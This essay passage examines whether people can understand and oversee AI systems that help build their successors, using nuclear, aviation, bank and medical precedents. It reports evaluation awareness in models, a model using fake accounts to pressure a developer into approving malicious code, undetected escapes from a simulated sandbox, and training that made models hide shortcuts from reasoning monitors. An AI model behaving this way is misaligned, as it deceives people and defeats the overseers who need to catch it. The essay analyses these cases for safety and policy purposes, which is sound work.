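The closest substitute for a requirements specification is a document describing how the model should behave. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you’re being tested or observed" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). This is a usable high-level requirement, since testers can try to compare behaviour in the two situations. But nobody has written the low-level requirements that would connect it to the model's billions of weights.

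Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, once hoped to fill this gap. Anthropic's team wanted to break a network into components that people could understand, then describe how they work together. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted its priorities substantially over the past year. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as inspecting a model's internal activity for signs of misbehaviour. Fully explaining a network's mechanisms has proved difficult. The newer tools already support some of Anthropic's monitors, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*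 (2025).

Some researchers think the original goal is still within reach. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, one of a network's small computing units. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, he and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the two directions in which a neuron can respond) have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

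This is the best reason for optimism, but he calls it a working hypothesis. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) admires the work but notes that outsiders don't know whether it applies to laboratories' models, whose designs are secret. A model of Qwen's size has more than a million neurons, so even 2% comes to tens of thousands of unexplained poles. And a list of what each neuron does doesn't explain how the neurons together produce a decision.

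Even if Cammarata is right and the rest of the work succeeds, interpretability would provide only half of what the Darlington inspectors had. They compared a table of what the software should do with a table of what it did. A full map of a network would show what it does, but the table of what it should do would stay mostly empty. An inspector could at least search the map for mechanisms that nobody would want, such as one that recognises safety tests, which would be a great improvement on current practice.

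### Challengers who know less than the builder

Effective challenge depends on the critic's competence, and AI may be overtaking the available critics. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts on eight AI research problems, including choosing training data and making a model resist malicious prompts. The person or model being tested only designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip, and isn't told whether its instructions come from a human. Each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time, to be used within 120 hours.

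The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for the models.

The main score compares the chip time a model and an expert need to reach the same result. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, equivalent to about 17 hours instead of 40, and cost $282 per attempt compared with $9,123 for an expert. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied so much between problems. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

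Regulators would want to hire experts like these but could seldom afford them. If these experts design experiments less efficiently than Opus 5.5, an ordinary examiner can't expect to improve on its designs.

But TasteVal tests how well models do research, and reviewing research takes somewhat different skills. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems where progress is quick and easy to measure. When they hid the scoring rules on four of them, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. The experts had worked with the rules visible, though, and with only four problems, a fall that size could be chance. TasteVal also doesn't test whether models can choose problems worth solving.

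The most useful finding for overseers, drawn from the transcripts, is that the models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any one-off improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. If repeated runs vary by two points and a new method gains one and a half, a careful expert will discount the gain, while the model may base its next ten experiments on it. Checking for this mistake is an ordinary part of a validator's job.

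Tests of judgement also show a human advantage. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated agreement among humans was 77%. However, the test treats the researchers' preferences as correct, so it would penalise a model for having better judgement than theirs. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading scholar has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

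A reviewer also doesn't have to be as skilled as the builder. Someone who could never have designed JPMorgan's risk model could still have seen that it divided by the wrong number. A less skilled reviewer can work well when the builder's claim comes with evidence that the reviewer can rerun, but works badly for omissions, such as the missing comparison between two sensors in the 737 MAX, because the reviewer has to know what should have been there.

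People will find omissions harder to notice as AI systems use methods that people did not invent. That may take a while, because none of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and the quality of the models' final results has doubled only about every 15 months. The experts' submissions contained no new components either. Humans can make useful criticisms of AI research for now, but regulators risk designing a permanent rule around an advantage that may be temporary.

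### A system that can react to its reviewers

AI models may behave differently because they are being observed, whereas conventional flight software usually doesn't. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described this problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of cases, according to a summary by the Chinese news site Ifeng. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

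A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic tried to measure whether its models act on it, using tools that examine their internal activity. In 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, these tools linked awareness of testing to a concrete choice, up from 32% for Opus 5. As cheema complains, Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that this suspicion rose sharply in tests of whether the model would resist shutdown, where an honest result matters most.

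A model that suspects it is being tested could behave better than usual, or worse because it thinks nobody will get hurt. In July 2026, during a UK AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran versions of the test and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

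That advice preserves the value of a failed test, but it doesn't help when the model passes. Newer models have behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of being tested. A bank validator almost never has to ask whether a credit model did well because it recognized the test.

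Overseers are also losing evidence they have relied on. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors, usually other AI systems, read it for signs of trouble. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to Ifeng, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best model.

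In another experiment, the monitor could see a model's actions but not its reasoning. Mythos 5.2, with its usual safeguards turned off, escaped the weakest simulated sandbox undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, so monitoring still works fairly well when misbehaviour takes many steps.

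Developers can destroy this evidence by accident. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. It reported that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty probably caused both changes. If a model writes that it will skip a step and then skips it, the penalty makes both the statement and the shortcut less likely. If it skips the step without saying so, it avoids the penalty, so training also makes it more likely to leave shortcuts unmentioned.

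A reviewer who looked only at the written reasoning would have reported a great improvement. Google cited the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. If AI agents chose the training settings, people might not notice a similar mistake, because the usual sign of trouble would have disappeared.

Companies react to inspections too. Boeing's staff chose how to describe MCAS with certification in mind. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly wants overseers to rely less on tests before release and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

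Observing real use is probably the best available check on a model that can recognise tests, since a model that behaves well in every real job does no harm. But such observation can't rule out a model that misbehaves only when a rare opportunity arises, and a developer may use a model to build its successor before any public deployment. Investigators could also search Volkswagen's software for the code that recognised a test, but a neural network may have no separate piece of code to find.

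### A builder and a checker with the same faults

If one AI system builds a model, another writes the tests and a third reviews the results, all three systems may descend from the same earlier model and so make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment is the classic evidence that even separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. Programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. More than one version failed on 1,255 of the million test inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the failures were independent. On some inputs, eight versions failed.

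Those programmers had not copied from each other, yet several made equivalent mistakes. AI systems from one developer can also share training data, training methods and even weights.

The results still support using more than one checker. On Knight and Leveson's figures, a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would have failed about one-twentieth as often as an average single version. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have been several hundred times more reliable than a single version. A second reviewer with different origins is therefore worth having, as long as nobody calculates the combined error rate by multiplying the two individual rates, which would assume independent failures.

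AI developers already depend on models to check related models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns cases where Claude broke into real companies' systems during security tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic first used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed this while preparing files for METR, and found a fourth incident in the missed transcripts.

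Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. At one minute per transcript, the review would take a person about 85 working years, so Anthropic could not realistically have done it without AI. Nothing suggests that Claude judged Claude models leniently, and the first omission looks more like an ordinary gap in a search. But the second search used a model related to the ones under investigation, and outsiders would have more reason to trust the result if a different developer's model had repeated the search.

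TasteVal has a similar weakness. An auditor based on Opus 5.5 looked for cheating by all the models, including Opus 5.5, and flagged none of that model's official submissions. Jaffe and Sherburn checked every flagged submission by hand, which removes false alarms but can't reveal cheating that the auditor missed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's own review of the company's risk assessment. This would be a problem only if it replaced an independent review.

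A fault could also pass from one generation of models to the next. UK AISI warns that if models misbehave while doing safety research, future models could be less safe in ways that are hard to detect. The institute has been simulating safety research to see whether Claude models would sabotage it.

Software engineers have known of a version of this problem since Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler often translates the source code of its own next version. Thompson showed that a corrupted compiler could insert a fault into that version, and into every version after it, that no one could find by reading the source code.

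Engineers have a good defence called diverse double-compiling, which the programmer David Wheeler developed. They translate the compiler's source code with an unrelated second compiler, then use the result to translate the same source again. If the original compiler has not been tampered with, the final program should match it bit for bit, so a mismatch shows that something is wrong.

The defence works because the same source code and settings should always give the same program. A developer could retrain a model using data and tools that a different AI had checked, but the two models' weights would differ for many harmless reasons, so the developer would have to compare their behaviour instead. Two models can behave alike in every test and still differ in an untested case. Separate origins are still useful for AI-built AI, but they give much weaker assurance than they do for compilers.

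### Too little time to understand

Understanding a system has always taken longer than its owners wanted. AI makes the gap much wider:

| Checking | Building |
|---|---|
| Darlington: 35 person-years for two programs with about 26,000 lines, including comments | Bun: one engineer, supervising Claude, ported about 535,000 lines in 11 days |
| Collins's altitude network: more than a year to agree how to show compliance | Anthropic: Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Mythos 5.2 in November |
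| 2011 bank guidance: at least one review a year | Best models' efficiency in TasteVal: doubling every three months |

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. At Darlington's rate of about 740 lines per person-year, inspecting the code involved would take roughly 720 person-years.

That comparison is unfair to Sumner, because no one needs to inspect a programming tool the way they inspect a reactor's shutdown system. A port is also unusually easy to check, since engineers can run the old and new programs side by side and investigate any difference. An old AI model doesn't show what its replacement should do, because the developer wants the new model to do things that the old one couldn't.

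Reviewers of ordinary software save time by looking only at what has changed. If a programmer changes ten lines, the reviewer can read those lines and trace what depends on them. This works less well for trained models, because further training can change almost every weight at once. The reviewer then has no small piece to look at and has to test the whole model again.

Overseers can become faster too. AI now writes machine-checkable proofs that used to take years, and a government team can finish a useful evaluation in about three weeks, as the US did with a Chinese model in July 2026. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time for about three or four such evaluations. But these evaluations measure what a model can do and how it behaves, and they wouldn't give anyone time to understand a training process in which agents had made thousands of decisions.

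The speed of AI development is also partly a choice. A government could make AI companies wait, as Ontario Hydro had to wait for its licence despite its interest bill, so speed alone doesn't rule out an understanding requirement. But waiting is riskier for an AI company, because a year's pause could put it several generations behind its competitors, whereas no rival power company could overtake Ontario Hydro during the inspection.

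In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI acknowledged that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage AI's risks. It offered to help companies develop better practices and said it was not seeking to impose requirements. Without requirements, the slowest and most careful reviewers will be under pressure to finish early, as JPMorgan's were.

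### No supervisor above states

A bank examiner can demand documents, and the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft. No one has that authority over both the United States and China. If rival states are to hold each other to an understanding requirement, each will have to persuade the other that its people understand what its AI systems are building, without handing over the designs.

States can already learn a good deal from models whose weights are public. Twenty-two days after the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of a US model from six months earlier, and it needed nobody's permission to evaluate them. But states can't learn from the weights whether Z.ai's engineers could explain how they had made the model,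 or what stronger models a company might be keeping private.

UK AISI has gone further by testing American companies' models before release, sometimes with the safeguards turned off. This shows a company can give a foreign government sensitive access. But Britain is a US ally, and UK AISI tests at the companies' invitation.

Rivals would need evidence that reveals less:

| What one state could offer | What it would show | What it would leave open |
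|---|---|---|
| A digital fingerprint of each month's training records, with inspectors later choosing entries to read | Nobody had altered the records since | Whether the entries were true or complete |
| An examination in which its reviewers look for faults that the other side planted in a harmless model | How good the reviewers are | Whether they review the secret models, and with the same care |
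| Foreign inspectors inside the laboratory | Whether staff can answer questions about real decisions | How to stop the inspectors from learning valuable secrets |

The examination is the most promising option, because it tests understanding more directly than paperwork does and need not expose secrets. Suppose the visiting side plants 20 different faults and the reviewers find all of them. If the faults are independent and typical, the visitors can be 95% confident that the reviewers would catch at least 86% of similar faults. A state could still send its best people to the examination and let a junior team, or another AI, approve the real models.

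Arms control offers a partial model for keeping secrets during an inspection. From the 1990s, American, Russian and international specialists worked on instruments with an "information barrier", which would measure weapons material but show the inspector only whether it met an agreed standard, such as containing more than a certain mass of plutonium. This could work because mass is a number and both sides can agree on how to measure it.

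Understanding has no such unit yet. Cammarata warns that his 90% depends on the threshold for what counts as one job, and he doesn't think a single score is important. In the proposal-judging test by Baig and colleagues, experienced researchers agreed only an estimated 77% of the time, after discussing their disagreements and keeping only the answers they felt strongly about. Unlike those researchers, government negotiators would have reason to mislead each other, and each government would favour whichever measure its own laboratories could pass.

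Comprehension is therefore too loosely defined, for now, for one state to accuse another of violating a requirement for it. A treaty could more easily set rules that inspectors can check, such as a minimum wait before a new model helps to train another, or a requirement that a person approve any change an AI system makes to its successor's training. Joint examinations of reviewers could supplement these rules. They would also give both sides the practice at measuring understanding that they need before they can agree on a threshold.

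Even a perfect measure of understanding might not reassure a rival state. If one state's scientists fully understood a system that could disable another's defences, they would also find the system easier to use.

### Drugs and surgeons that nobody can fully explain

People already rely on drugs and experts whose workings they can't explain. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. Nobody can inspect a surgeon's brain and trace the decision to operate. If that is acceptable, critics can reasonably ask why AI should have to meet a higher standard.

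Aspirin is a good precedent for using a model without understanding how it works, if the model has fixed weights and a narrow job, such as reading X-rays. Doctors can test either one on thousands of patients and stop using it if the results are bad. Aspirin is a poor precedent for AI-built AI because, unlike a drug, an AI may detect that it is being tested and may help design its successor.

Drug approval also depends on someone with the authority to refuse it. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide, which was already on sale in Europe. She didn't know how it worked or that it caused severe birth defects, but she thought the company's evidence of safety was inadequate and kept asking for more. Her case suggests that a regulator can protect the public without knowing how a product works, if it understands the evidence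 and can withhold approval.

Surgeons are a closer comparison because they can behave better under observation, hide mistakes and pass on bad habits to their trainees. Hospitals manage these risks with licences, supervision and records of results. Developers could reasonably use the same methods for AI systems that do ordinary work.

However, surgeons differ from one another, so if one is dangerous, that does not mean the others are, and the dangerous one can operate on only a few patients a day. If a widely used model has a dangerous flaw, every copy has it. People also have long experience of how other people fail, so an examiner who sees a surgeon operate well while tired can predict something about the next operation. An AI system's good performance on one task is a less reliable guide to its performance on another.

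Surgeons train their successors, but each generation takes decades, and many independent teachers and hospitals see the results before the next one takes over. Surgery would be a closer precedent for AI-built AI if a single surgeon trained and examined every new surgeon in the world, and a new generation took over every two months. Few patients would accept that arrangement, even though they already accept surgery without understanding how surgeons think.
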